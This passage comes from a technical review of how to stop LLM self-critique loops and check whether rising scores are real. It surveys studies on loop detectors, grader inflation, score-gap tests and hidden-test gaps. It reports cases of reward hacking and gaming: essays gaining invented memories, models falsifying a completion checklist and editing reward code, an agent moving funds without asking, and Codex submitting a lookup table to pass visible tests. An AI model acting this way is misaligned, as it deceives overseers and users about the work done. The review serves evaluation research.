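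Tacheny classifies loops by how the embeddings of their outputs move. A contractive loop settles in one cluster of similar texts, an oscillatory loop alternates among several clusters, and an exploratory loop never settles. In his experiments, repeated paraphrasing was contractive, and no loop oscillated. This need not contradict the two-step cycles, because the two studies measured different things. If a model alternates between two wordings of the same idea, the edit distance goes up and down while the embedding barely moves. A developer who tracks only embeddings would probably mistake this cycle for convergence.

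How often critique loops cycle is less certain, because neither study included a critique and each round started from the previous text alone. Wang and colleagues also carried forward the most probable of ten candidates each time, which probably encourages repetition. They attribute the cycles to invertibility, meaning that a model can go from the new text back to the old one about as easily as it went forward. Rewording is invertible, but correcting a wrong date is not, since nothing in the task favours restoring it. If they are right, a cycle in a critique loop suggests that the model has been rewording the draft, although conflicting criteria could also cause one.

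### How quickly change dies away

*The Mirror Loop* tested 144 sequences of ten rounds each, split evenly among three small models and four kinds of task: arithmetic, code, explanation and reflection. In half of the sequences, the model only critiqued and revised its own output. In the other half, it also received one outside check at round 3, such as a calculation or a factual check.

Without the check, the mean edit distance between successive drafts fell from 0.193 in rounds 1 and 2 to 0.087 in rounds 6 and 7.

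| Model | Rounds 1–2 | Rounds 6–7 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.172 | 0.071 | 59% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.143 | 0.023 | 84% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.265 | 0.167 | 37% |
| All three | 0.193 | 0.087 | 55% |

On arithmetic and code, accuracy stayed level or fell slightly as the revisions got smaller, so the smaller revisions did not mean the answers were becoming correct. The paper describes the models as converging on "stable error". Revisions also got smaller in cases where the first answer left room for improvement, so the trend did not come only from right answers that needed no revision.

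Outside the checking step, the prompt told the model to improve or correct its answer without adding new information. This makes the decline less surprising, because the model could do little but reword. A loop that asks for missing content might keep changing the answer for longer.

After the outside check, the mean edit distance rose 28%, from 0.148 in round 2 to 0.190 in round 4. The paper presents this as a sign that outside evidence restarts the loop. But the check also supplies new text, such as the result of a calculation, that the model can copy into its answer. Copying it raises the edit distance whether or not the answer improves. A fairer test would give other runs an equally long remark with no useful content in place of the check, then compare how many wrong answers each group corrects.

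### The proposed loop detector

*The Mirror Loop* proposes a detector that needs no training. It flags a sequence when, over three rounds, the average embedding distance and the share of new word triples are both below about 0.05. Requiring both makes sense. In the bridge example, swapping synonyms would probably change the embedding very little, but 86% of the triples were new, so the detector would not fire. It could catch a loop that cycles between two wordings, since old phrases don't count as new, but it would miss one that cycles between drafts with different meanings, because the embedding distance would stay high.

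Nobody has yet shown how well the detector works. For a planned test on 25 looping and 25 progressing sequences, the paper forecasts a precision (the share of flagged sequences that really are looping) above 0.85 and a recall (the share of looping sequences that are flagged) above 0.80. Precision would be lower where loops are rarer. At exactly the forecast values, the detector would flag 20 of the looping sequences in the test and about 3.5 of the progressing ones, a false-alarm rate of 14%. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, if only one sequence in ten were looping, it would flag about 8 looping and 13 progressing sequences in every 100, and its precision would drop to about 39%.

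The study also applied a related rule, which counted a sequence as having reached a plateau once its three-round average edit distance stayed below 0.05. Only 9 of the 24 GPT-4o-mini sequences without an outside check met this rule, typically at round 5. With a stricter cutoff of 0.02, only 4 did, typically at round 8. Average edit distance fell in all three models, but most individual GPT-4o-mini sequences kept changing by more than either cutoff. The average curve is therefore a poor guide for a developer, who has to decide about one sequence at a time.

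The detector also can't tell a stalled loop from a finished one. According to the paper, the detector may raise false alarms when the right answer is short and stable.

### Requiring the text and the score to settle together

Adding the grader's score gives a second signal. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *AstroReview*, describe a system in which one agent revises proposals for telescope time and another reviews them, both running on the same model, Qwen2.5-72B. After each round, a gate stops the loop if two conditions hold:

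- the cosine similarity between the new draft and the previous one is above 0.90
- the score has changed by less than one point

It also stops the loop after three rounds in any case.

The gate requires both conditions because either one can hold by accident. The writing agent sometimes answered criticism with superficial, near-duplicate edits, and the reviewer sometimes repeated almost the same comments, a pattern the paper calls "model inertia". If the loop relied on similarity alone, one superficial revision would stop it. Random variation in the grading can also leave the score unchanged even though the draft has changed a great deal.

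The experiment illustrates this well, although the paper does not present it that way. In the first revision, the mean score fell by 0.99 points, which the paper treats as an improvement, and the acceptance rate rose from about 33% to 99%. Because the score change was just under the one-point limit, the score condition would, on average, have counted the most important revision as stagnation, and only the similarity condition could have kept the loop going. The second revision changed the score by 0.09 points and the acceptance rate by less than one percentage point.

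The acceptance rate comes from the system's own reviewer, so it is weak evidence that the proposals improved. In a separate test, a single reviewer accepted 80% of abstracts that had won time on the Hubble Space Telescope and rejected only 58% of deliberately degraded ones, for a discrimination (J) of about 0.38. The 99% acceptance rate for revised drafts is higher than the rate for genuine winners. Either the revisions were remarkably good, or they suited this reviewer better than they would have suited a panel of astronomers.

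Requiring both a steady score and a draft similar to the previous one makes an accidental stop less likely, but a loop that has settled on a bad draft with a steady score meets both conditions. Because the gate compares each draft only with the previous one, a loop that alternates between two quite different versions would never meet the similarity condition and would run until the round limit. Rules based on the expected gain from another round avoid some of these problems, but they require estimates of how often a round repairs or damages a draft.

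### When change and progress come apart

Most stopping rules of this kind assume that progress shows up as change in the output. Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025), in *Another Turn, Better Output?*, tested four models over 12 turns on 50 problems in each of three areas (scientific ideas, data-science code and difficult mathematics). From the second turn on, the prompt contained only the model's previous output and a short instruction, such as to improve it or elaborate on each step. The original task was not repeated, and there was no separate critique.

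The researchers recorded four quantities at each turn:

- drift from origin, the embedding distance from the first output
- volatility, the embedding distance from the previous output
- lexical novelty, the share of two- and three-word phrases that had not appeared before
- growth factor, the length of the output relative to the first one, in lines for code and words for the other tasks

For code, both volatility and correctness collapsed after the second turn. In runs where the later instructions were to improve speed, Claude Sonnet 4 passed the tests on 90% of problems at the first turn, but the stronger models' pass rates often fell close to zero by the fourth turn. Under vague instructions, Claude's programs grew to more than 40 times their original length, with little new phrasing. Length is therefore worth logging, because an output can grow while its embedding barely changes. The experiment's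 design probably explains part of the drop in correctness, because the later prompts no longer included the task, which the models needed to work out what the tests required. Most self-critique loops keep the task in the prompt.

In mathematics, accuracy rose even though the outputs changed very little. For most models, volatility stayed below 0.05 after the first turn, which is also the embedding cutoff in the proposed loop detector. Yet most of the newly correct solutions appeared between turns 8 and 12. Over the 12 turns, Claude's accuracy rose from 32.4% to 45.2% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 6.9% to 40.5%. When told to elaborate, Llama reached about 82%, even though its lexical novelty had fallen to 0.010. A rule that ends a loop when volatility and novelty are both low might have stopped these runs while they were still improving.

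That last result needs confirmation. An accuracy of 82% on problems chosen for their difficulty would be remarkable for a model with 8 billion parameters. The Gemini model that graded the answers had the reference solution, but it received all 12 turns together, so the earlier turns may have affected its grading of the later ones. Grading each turn separately, in a fresh context, would show how much of the gain is real. Even a much smaller late gain would mean that a loop isn't necessarily finished when its output changes little between turns.

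### Why agreement between drafts does not establish correctness

Two drafts can agree because both are right or because both contain the same mistake. Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Epistemic Stability*, encountered this problem at Trane Technologies, a maker of heating and cooling equipment. They asked GPT-5 for the same project plan up to five times, stopped when two successive answers had a similarity score of at least 0.85, and kept the last answer. They concluded that two answers can be very similar "while sharing the same systematic omission".

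Their records also show the opposite failure, in which the rule sometimes fired on plans with materially different task lists. For example, one plan included setting up automated building and testing, and the other left it out. The model that wrote the plans also rated their similarity, and it seems to have given more weight to their structure than to their contents. A similarity score above the cutoff therefore didn't guarantee that the plans were complete or that they had the same contents.

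The researchers compared independent answers to one prompt, not successive revisions. Revisions are likely to share even more mistakes, because each starts from the previous text. In 100 runs, the same model judged the final answer better than the first in 75 and worse in 7. This margin is puzzling because the final answer came from the same prompt and used nothing from the earlier attempts. It may reflect the judge's preferences more than the quality of the plans.

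Freeman and colleagues then replaced the similarity rule with a critique that had to name exactly three flaws, followed by one revision. The judge preferred the revised answer in all 10 trials, but that is too few to support a firm conclusion. Requiring a fixed number of flaws prevents an empty critique, but it also prevents the critic from reporting that a draft is finished.

Checking a sample of settled drafts for correctness partly addresses the problem of shared errors. A developer samples loops that met the stopping rule and uses people, hidden tests or a reference source to check whether the final drafts are right. If 10 of 50 are wrong, about 20% of the loops that look finished have stalled, with a 95% confidence interval of 11% to 33%. Even if none of the 50 is wrong, the true share could still be as high as about 6%. This gives an error rate for the stopping rule, but it can't identify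 which of the unchecked loops have stalled. Checking a second sample of loops that are still changing shows whether settled drafts are more likely to be right. If both groups contain the same share of wrong drafts, the stopping rule saves money but doesn't indicate quality.

### Checking revisions against their critiques

Another partial answer does apply to individual loops. If a critique names a defect and the next draft leaves it in place, the loop isn't finished, however stable the text has become. Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page*, studied this link between critique and revision in a system that writes interactive web pages. One model writes a page, judges from the code alone whether it meets each requirement, proposes repairs, and rewrites it. An automated browser then tests both versions by clicking through them. The browser test's verdicts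 agreed with one human reviewer on 88% of 300 cases and with another on 90%.

The browser tests make it possible to see where a failed round went wrong.

| Source of failure | What the critique contained | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong critique | It blamed a hidden checkbox for broken message selection, but selection already worked | The revision updated the checkbox, and the tests passed both before and after |
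| Misdirected guidance | It correctly noted that search tabs lacked result counts, but proposed an unrelated change | The revision made the change, and the counts were still missing |
| Incomplete guidance | It found one missing piece of code but overlooked a second bug | The revision added the code, and the test still failed |
| Failed edit | It correctly asked for a missing link between a button and its function | One revision left the link out and failed, while another added it and passed |
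| New damage | It correctly asked for a visible sign that the user had liked a topic | The revision confused the user's own like with the total, and a working counter broke |

The paper does not report how often each failure occurs. Madaan and colleagues inspected 35 failed loops from 2023 models and found that bad critiques were far more common than failed edits.

Meng and colleagues use two separate numbers for the quality of a critique. The first is how well it tells satisfied requirements from violated ones, calculated in the same way as J. The second is its helpfulness:

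H = average test score of the revisions that follow the critique − test score of the original page

Two critiques can judge an output equally well but differ in how much they help the revision. For a petition page, two critiques gave the same verdicts on every requirement and had the same discrimination score of 0.75. Both noted that signing was broken, but only one identified the cause, that opening the petition had the same effect as signing it. The revision based on that critique worked, while the other revision followed its critique's advice and fixed nothing.

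To apply this to an ordinary log, a developer needs critiques specific enough to check. AstroReview's reviewer has to quote the exact passage it criticizes. Before Wang and colleagues added this rule, the writing agent often edited unrelated sections and occasionally changed text that had been correct. When the passage is quoted, a developer can compare the two drafts to see whether the revision changed it. If the passage is unchanged, the edit failed. If it changed but the same complaint returns in the next round, the guidance was probably weak or the critique was wrong.

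Running several revisions from the same critique helps show whether a loop stalled because of a poor critique or a failed revision. Meng and colleagues use three revisions per critique during training. If one of them fixes the defect, the critique was adequate and the other revisions failed. If none does, the critique is more likely to be at fault. Recognising a wrong critique still requires outside evidence, such as a test that already passed before the revision.

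None of this helps when the critic approves almost everything, as in the *Self-Refine* maths experiment, because the log then contains hardly any unfinished requests. A developer can test the critic by planting a known mistake in a settled draft, such as changing June back to May, and running one more round. If the critic misses the mistake, its approval is weak evidence that the rest of the draft is correct.

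Wang and colleagues similarly degraded the successful Hubble abstracts by deleting about a third of the sentences, shuffling the rest, and replacing precise figures and instrument names with vague ones. A single reviewer rejected 58% of the damaged abstracts, but the system rejected only 47% with a second reviewer, a summary review and a verification step added. The researchers point out that the damaged versions still described attractive targets, so they were not equivalent to real rejected proposals. Planted mistakes are not equivalent to real ones either, and a critic that detects a wrong month may still miss a subtle error of reasoning.

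## How can a rising score be tested for grader gaming?

A score can rise from round to round because the drafts are getting better, because the grader is making different mistakes, or both. The score alone doesn't show which, so a grader that wasn't used in the loop has to grade the same drafts.

### What has to change for acceptance to mislead

The identity behind the pass-rate correction also shows when a rising acceptance rate can mislead. With g as the share of good drafts,

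acceptance rate = false-acceptance rate + J × g

If the grader's two error rates stay fixed, J is also fixed, and any change in g changes the acceptance rate by J times as much. As long as J is positive, the two move in the same direction. Apart from chance variation in a small sample, acceptance can rise while quality falls only if the grader's error rates change. Here is an invented case in which they do:

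| | First drafts | Final drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of good drafts | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| False-acceptance rate | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| False-rejection rate | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| J | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Acceptance rate | 0.69 | 0.75 |

With the original error rates, the acceptance rate would have fallen to 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.55. The other 20 percentage points come from the grader accepting more bad drafts than before. Acceptance is also weaker evidence that a draft is good, since 91% of the accepted first drafts were good, compared with 60% of the accepted final drafts.

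A grader's error rates can change even if it would judge any given draft exactly as before. For example, its false-acceptance rate can rise because the remaining mistakes are harder to notice, as the word-coverage results suggested. That rate can also rise because earlier drafts, critiques and scores accumulate in the grader's prompt. Grading the same drafts in a fresh context removes only the second cause.

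### The essay experiment

Pan and colleagues were the first to clearly demonstrate a loop whose grades rose while human ratings of the same text did not. They started with 23 human-written personal essays for college applications. In each round, a model acting as judge graded the essay and suggested improvements, then the same model, with a different prompt, acted as author and rewrote it. Five rounds produced six versions of each essay, counting the original. The prompts required the judge to suggest improvements even to a well-written essay and the author to make real edits, so the loop could not stop early.

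The judge scored grammar and punctuation ("conventions"), depth of reflection, detail and style from 1 to 10, then gave an overall score. GPT-3.5 played both judge and author in one set of loops, and GPT-4 played both in another. The researchers also independently varied whether each role saw one or three earlier rounds, which made four settings. They ran 92 loops per model.

Two gradings outside the loop used the same rubric. Three human raters scored each version. They came from a pool of 23 native English speakers who had a humanities degree or taught a humanities subject, and no rater saw two versions of the same essay. The model also graded each version without seeing the earlier dialogue, and these grades did not influence later drafts.

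With GPT-3.5, the in-loop judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. The in-loop scores then rose well above the human scores and levelled off, while the human scores fell in the last round. When GPT-3.5 graded the essays afresh, its scores stayed close to the human ones. The paper plots these averages but doesn't list them, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

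Human scores kept rising along with the judge's on only one rubric item, conventions. On the others, human scores either stopped improving after the first rewrite or fell in the last few. GPT-4 inflated its grades less. Human scores lagged behind its grades in the middle rounds but were rising again by the end.

The paper prints one complete GPT-3.5 log, for an essay about leading a school choral-speaking team. The judge's feedback was to include more reflection on how the experience had shaped the writer's leadership. The next draft added two sentences asserting that it had, and the depth score rose from 7 to 9. The draft after that was identical, yet the depth score fell from 9 to 8 and the detail score from 9 to 7. This is only one log, but a test for gaming has to allow for changes of one or two points on the same text.

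### Shared context or earlier scores?

Pan and colleagues attribute the inflation to shared context. The gap between in-loop and human scores was clear when judge and author saw the same number of earlier rounds, and it was larger with three rounds each than with one. When the numbers differed, the gap was not statistically significant. The length of the history can't be the whole cause, because a pair that sees three rounds and one round has more context in total than a pair that sees one each. Pan and colleagues hypothesize that a model playing both roles with the same history makes the same errors in interpreting the rubric in each role, so revisions drift towards text that author and judge both overrate.

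The fresh-context grades count against part of this explanation. If the essays had become text that GPT-3.5 overrates, it should also have overrated them in a fresh context, but it didn't. Something in the conversation seems to have raised the grades.

Anchoring on earlier scores could explain only part of these results. The judge saw at least one earlier round in all four settings, so anchoring was possible, and it could explain the end of the GPT-3.5 curve, where the judge's scores stayed high as the human ones fell. But a judge that drifts towards its own earlier, lower scores should raise them too slowly, not too fast. Anchoring also doesn't explain why it would matter how much of the history the author saw. Kapetanovic and colleagues didn't find that describing a text as a revision makes a judge generous, either. In their test of GPT-4.1 on one story, that description alone lowered the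 average grade from 5.00 to 4.80.

However, that last pattern may not be real. A significant gap in one setting and a non-significant gap in another don't show that the two gaps differ, and each setting had only 23 essays. The judge may also reward the author for following its advice. In the choral-speaking log, the judge asked for a reflection and then praised the second rewrite for containing it.

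The experiment traces the problem to the judge's context but doesn't identify which part is responsible. Fresh-context grading removes all of that context. Two further settings would help identify the responsible part. In one, the judge would still steer the loop but receive no history. In the other, it would receive the earlier drafts and critiques without the scores.

### The score-gap test

The essay experiment suggests a test that any developer with a full log can run. Let S₀ and S_T be the in-loop grader's scores for the first and last drafts of a loop, and let R₀ and R_T be a second grader's scores for the same two drafts. Then

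score gap = (S_T − S₀) − (R_T − R₀)

Each score equals the draft's true quality plus that grader's error. Both graders scored the same drafts, so true quality cancels, and

score gap = change in the in-loop grader's error − change in the second grader's error

A positive gap means that the in-loop grader became more lenient relative to the second one. To tell whether the output also improved, the developer has to look at the second grader's own gain, R_T − R₀. A positive gap with no gain is the characteristic sign of grader gaming. If there is a clear gain, the loop improved the output, but the in-loop grader's scores overstate the improvement.

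The second grader can be the same model in a fresh context, a different model or a person, and each choice detects different errors.

| Second grader | What a positive gap can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, fresh context | Inflation from earlier drafts, critiques and scores | Anything the model overrates even without the history |
| Different model, fresh context | The above, plus tastes and oversights peculiar to the first model | Faults that both models overlook |
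| Human raters | The above, plus faults that models overlook and people notice | Faults that people can't see in the text, and small changes lost in the noise |

A fresh-context grader still needs the task, the requirements and any source material. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested three judges on a benchmark of claims that should be checked against source texts. Their J was between 0.13 and 0.17 when they saw only the claims, and between 0.55 and 0.59 when they also saw the sources (converted from the paper's balanced accuracy). The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but paying more didn't make up for the missing sources. A second grader without this material would mostly add noise to the comparison.

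Differences in scale can also create a gap. A second grader that gives nearly everything a 4 or a 5 will show only a small gain even if it detects every improvement. The developer can score a set of human-labelled drafts with both graders to see how many points each awards for the same difference in quality. Asking the second grader which of two drafts is better, without identifying the revision, avoids the scale problem but shows only the direction of the change. The developer also has to vary which draft comes first, because many graders favour drafts in a particular position.

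### The test applied to a slide editor

*ACE* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) ran a version of this test on a system that edits slide presentations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 makes the edits. GPT-5.5 scores how well they follow the user's instruction, from 0 to 5, and writes a critique that becomes the next instruction. The loop stops when the score reaches 4 or after three rounds. Of 53 tasks, 35 reached 4 on the first attempt and the other 18 went on to further rounds.

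| Grader | Average gain, 18 revised decks | Average change, 35 unrevised decks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (in the loop) | +0.94 | +0.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.61 | +0.03 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +0.56 | +0.17 |

The score gap is 0.33 points against Claude and 0.38 against Gemini. The right-hand column is a useful control because its decks were identical both times, so any change in their scores is grading noise. The noise is well below the gains, but it contributes to the paper's headline figure, an average gain of 0.41 points over all 53 tasks. Weighting the two GPT-5.5 figures by the number of decks reproduces that 0.41, and about 0.09 of it comes from unedited decks.

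Jang and colleagues conclude that at most about a third of the gain is specific to the in-loop grader, but this figure is better read as a rough estimate than as an upper limit. The real share could be smaller because the 18 tasks entered the loop only after GPT-5.5 had scored them below 4. Some of those scores were probably low by chance and would have risen on a second grading without any edit. The stopping rule also inflates the gain, since a lucky high score ends the loop. Neither kind of luck carries over to the outside graders' scores. A developer can avoid the problem by rescoring the first and last drafts with the in-loop prompt and using those scores instead of the ones that controlled the loop.

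The share could also be larger. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the two outside graders, made these edits, although the paper describes both graders as uninvolved in producing the decks. Only Gemini is therefore independent of both the editor and the in-loop grader. All three models may also overlook the same faults.

Human judgements suggest that the decks did improve. Volunteers compared the first and final versions for 17 of the tasks without knowing which was which. They preferred the final version in 48% of judgements and the first in 11%, and called the rest a tie. The raters were lab members and industry colleagues with no design expertise, and the developers were testing their own product. Even so, the evidence points to real improvement with an inflated score, a different outcome from that of the late GPT-3.5 essays.

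### Counting loops, not gradings

Uncertainty about the score gap depends mainly on how many separate loops the developer has tested. Suppose eight loops have gaps of 2, 0, 1, 1, 0, 3, −1 and 2 points. The average is 1.0, and the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.1 to 2.1, so the data are compatible with no inflation. If the developer grades every draft five times, gets the same scores each time, and treats the 40 results as independent, the interval shrinks to between 0.6 and 1.4, even though the extra gradings add no information about how a ninth loop would behave.

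Kapetanovic and colleagues had the same problem on a larger scale, with thousands of scores for each text. They averaged the scores for each text, then estimated the uncertainty by resampling texts. The equivalent here is to compute one gap per loop and resample whole loops. If several loops start from the same task, the unit to resample is the task. In the slide-editing study, the human preference for revised decks has a p-value below 0.001 when every vote counts separately and 0.013 when each of the 17 tasks counts once.

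Repeated grading is still worth doing because it measures the grader's noise. *Reels-RSI* (2026) describes a loop that tries to improve a program for making explainer videos. When one judge scored each of 16 videos three times, the scores for a given video had a typical standard deviation of only 1.3 points on a scale from 20 to 100. But even with this consistent judge, there was no evidence that the loop had improved the program, because the new version led the old one by an average of just 0.8 points over eight topics, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.70).

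### Blind spots that writer and grader share

The score gap's main weakness is that it is zero when both graders inflate their scores by the same amount, however large. This can happen when a revision introduces a fault that neither grader can detect.

Kumar and colleagues give an example from a collection of answers that models wrote using retrieved passages. A user had asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the model answered that the passages didn't contain enough information, though one of them gave a price range per square foot. A judge that saw only the answer found nothing wrong with it in three independent runs, but flagged the error once it could read the passages. Agreement among three fresh-context gradings is therefore weak evidence if all three lack the same document.

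Acting on such a judge's critique can make answers worse. On a set of instruction-following tasks, Kumar and colleagues had a model revise its answers using feedback from a judge that could not see the instructions. The share of requirements that the answers met fell from 84% to 70%, and each further round lowered it again. Telling the model to revise, with no feedback, raised the share to 87%. In an exploratory test, the judge saw the user's request but not the requirements, as would happen if a developer kept them in a separate system prompt. The decline was nearly as large. A program scored the answers, so the decline can't reflect another model's leniency or strictness.

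Model graders may also miss gaming because they share the same tastes. Post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, makes the model's writing more predictable. If it also taught graders to prefer predictable writing, a loop could drift towards bland text with every model grader approving. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) tested this by asking models at different stages of training which of two stories was better. Post-training did not increase any grader's preference for the more predictable story by as much as one percentage point. Post-training is therefore an unlikely source of shared taste in stories, but the test doesn't rule out tastes that models acquire earlier.

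Human raters can be fooled too. In the GPT-4 log that Pan and colleagues print, the original essay is a general reflection on happiness, and the judge asks for personal anecdotes. The model adds a lonely semester at college and, in the next rewrite, a best friend named Lisa who is a successful lawyer. Neither appears in the original. By the third rewrite, the judge gives full marks on every item, up from scores of 6 to 8. Invented memories are a serious defect in a college application, but a rater who sees only one essay and a rubric about style and depth can't tell that they are invented. Only someone who knows the applicant's life could correct the score. For code, a hidden test can provide this outside check, and for many other tasks a real outcome can.

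### Side effects and changes of strategy

Jane Pan and colleagues call the grade inflation in their essay loop "in-context reward hacking". *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Alexander Pan, Erik Jones, Meena Jagadeesan and Jacob Steinhardt, 2024) uses the term more broadly, for a loop that optimizes its stated objective but causes harmful side effects. The paper distinguishes two mechanisms.

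In output refinement, a model repeatedly rewrites the same text in response to feedback. Pan and colleagues give the example of a model that revises tweets to attract more engagement. They report that engagement rose, according to simulated readers, and so did toxicity. The score-gap test would not detect this, because engagement really did increase and a second grader measuring it would also give rising scores. Detecting the harm requires a separate score for toxicity, and in general one for each side effect that matters.

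Keeping high-scoring drafts in the prompt may strengthen output refinement, because drafts that exploit a flaw in the scorer lead later drafts to exploit it too. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute* (2025) gives this theoretical argument as a limitation of its own method.

In policy refinement, the model changes its approach to the task. A payment agent that receives an "insufficient funds" error might move money from another account without asking. It then pays the invoice, and a grader that checks only for payment marks the task as successful.

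*Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024) shows how reflection on a low score can lead to this kind of change. In its checklist task, a user asks the model to confirm that every step is complete before an expensive training run. Some steps that the model was responsible for are still undone. The model gets a reward of 1 for recording the list as complete and −1 otherwise. After a low reward, the prompt asks it to reflect on how to do better, and it tries again with its earlier attempts still in its context.

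On a version of this task, GPT-4o-mini never falsified the checklist in 10,000 single attempts but did so in 2% of runs with reflection. GPT-4o's rate for single attempts was 0.2%. The experiment also tested o1-mini and o1-preview, and the highest rate with reflection among the four models was 97%. The reflection rates are cumulative, so a run counts if any of its attempts succeeds. The experiment shows that models can use reflection to find a dishonest strategy that they almost never find in single attempts. It doesn't show how often they would choose such a strategy if honest work also earned the reward, because the task offers no honest way to earn it.

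In the most extreme task, the model could go beyond falsifying a checklist and edit the code that computed its reward. It never did this through reflection alone, but only after the researchers had fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on examples of successful gaming from the earlier tasks, which they had collected with the help of reflection. Even then, the behavior was very rare and appeared in two of three training runs.

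A second grader that reads only the completed checklist would make the same error as the reward function, so the gap between their scores would be zero. To detect the problem, the second grader would need evidence of whether the work was done.

### Evidence from newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the essay experiment on models from 2025 or 2026 with several rounds, human raters and the same model grading afresh. The evidence for its central result therefore comes from GPT-3.5, with a weaker effect in GPT-4. The slide-editing study is the closest test of newer models, but it used different models to write and to grade, and most of its tasks ended after one round. It may have found less score inflation because of either difference or because the models were better.

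In a less reassuring comparison, *STRIVE* (2026) had models write text at set levels of plausibility, either in a single pass or with iterative refinement, and had two model judges label the results. For the two closed-source writers, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share of outputs the GPT judge labelled "gold" rose from 28.3% with a single-pass method to 74.8% with refinement, while the Qwen judge's share fell from 51.7% to 48.7%. The changes measured by the two judges differ by 49.5 percentage points.

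Without human labels, this disagreement doesn't establish that the first judge was wrong. The paper uses the Qwen judge to cross-check the GPT judge for these writers, not to replace it. Over all six writers, the Qwen judge did record a large gain, from about 36% to between 65% and 68%. But it had also supplied the feedback for the open-source writers, so the paper calls those results self-evaluation.

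*Specification Self-Correction* (2025) studied a related problem, in which the written instructions contain a loophole. In creative writing and coding tasks, models initially exploited the loophole 50% to 70% of the time. The researchers then had each model criticise its own answer and use the critique to rewrite the instructions, which typically reduced the flaw by more than 90%. They had planted the loopholes, so they knew what to look for when they measured the repair. A developer whose grader has an unknown weakness has to find it before measuring a repair.

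## What do measurements outside the loop show?

When the output is code, a developer can check a rising score without asking a second grader for its opinion, by holding back some of the tests. The loop sees one set of tests and revises the program until it passes them. Afterwards, the developer runs a hidden set on the same program and computes

test gap = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate

If both sets check the same requirements, a program that meets them should pass both. A large gap between the pass rates means the visible pass rate overstates how well the program works. Gaming is one possible reason.

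### The gap in large programming tasks

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to 30 tasks, ranging from a reader for a common data format (about 1,500 lines of code) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000 lines). Each task has a written specification and, on average, 59 visible and 93 hidden tests. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the hidden tests combine them. For a database, separate visible tests cover joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, and a hidden test may require all three in one query. The specification requires these combinations, and a reference program passes both sets of tests.

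The loops used three coding agents: Codex, Claude Code, and OpenCode, which ran several other models. An outer program called the agent repeatedly and chose whether it would next revise the latest draft, the best draft so far, or a draft found by searching a branching tree.

Nearly all the loops ended with visible pass rates close to 100%, but their hidden pass rates varied widely. The gap between them grew with task size, and its 90th percentile rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines, where one program passed every visible test and no hidden ones. Length accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in the gap. Weaker models had larger gaps than stronger ones, although their visible pass rates were almost the same.

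None of the three search strategies removed the gap. Claude Code's gap was roughly 43 to 48 points under all of them. Codex had its largest gap when keeping the best draft so far, and OpenCode had its largest with tree search. Running longer didn't reliably reduce the gap either. The typical gap stayed above zero throughout, and the worst gaps often grew in later steps.

### Exploits, overfitting and honest failure

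The most blatant exploit in the study came from Codex, which was asked to write a C compiler. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table, and submitted a program that looked up the stored answer for each input. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier draft in the same run was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search selected the lookup table because it passed more of the visible tests.

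Deliberate exploits were rare. A more typical failure was a database that passed 100% of the visible tests but 35% of the hidden ones. The agent had written separate code for each feature, with no shared record of which columns a query was using, so the grouping code couldn't find columns that came from a joined table. Zhao and colleagues count this as moderate reward hacking but say it wasn't deliberate.

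At least three different things can therefore produce a gap:

- **An exploit** raises the score by bypassing the task, as the lookup table did.
- **Overfitting** occurs when a program attempts the task but depends on details of the visible cases, such as their size or format.
- **An honest failure** occurs when a program really does what the visible tests check but can't meet the harder requirements in the hidden tests.

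Exploits and overfitting both count as grader gaming in the broad sense, which doesn't require intent. An honest failure doesn't count if the hidden pass rate rises with the visible one, even if the hidden rate stays lower.

Hidden tests harder than the visible ones can't distinguish these causes, because all three kinds of program may fail them. A third set of new tests, of the same kind and difficulty as the visible ones, would help. The lookup table would fail them, and an overfitted program would do worse on them than on the visible tests. The database would probably pass, since each of its features works alone. Reading the code, or having a monitor read the log, can then distinguish an exploit from overfitting.

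One of the study's cases shows that a gap between visible and hidden test scores can arise without gaming of the visible tests. Claude Opus 4.6 had written a C compiler under human supervision, using a different and much larger test suite. On SpecBench's compiler task, this compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points. It handled valid programs well but also accepted invalid ones, such as a program that passes three values to a function that takes two. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as optimisation against a test suite that contained only valid programs. But nobody had optimised the compiler against SpecBench's visible tests, so the gap must partly reflect what the hidden tests cover. Hidden-test coverage may also explain some of the gap for the autonomous agents, whose median gap on this task was 55 points.

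A gap of zero isn't evidence of quality either. Some compilers in the study had no gap because they didn't work at all. A developer should therefore report both pass rates as well as the difference between them.

### Adding harder tests to the visible set

If an agent neglects combinations of features because no visible test covers them, adding tests that do should help. Zhao and colleagues added such tests and kept the hidden tests the same. The gap fell from 35 to 9 points on the database task, grew by 25 points on the C compiler, and barely changed on several other tasks. They conclude that richer tests help an agent that can handle the combinations but has had no signal to do so, and can widen the gap when the combinations are too hard for it.

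The gap is an awkward measure for this experiment because adding harder visible tests can shrink it without improving the program. Suppose a program passes 100% of the visible tests and 65% of the hidden ones. If the developer adds visible tests that the program fails, lowering its visible pass rate to 75%, the gap shrinks from 35 to 10 points even though the program hasn't changed. The hidden pass rate is the better measure of whether richer tests improved the program, but the database task has only 11 hidden tests, so each one changes that rate by about 9 points.

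### Gains that disappear in real use

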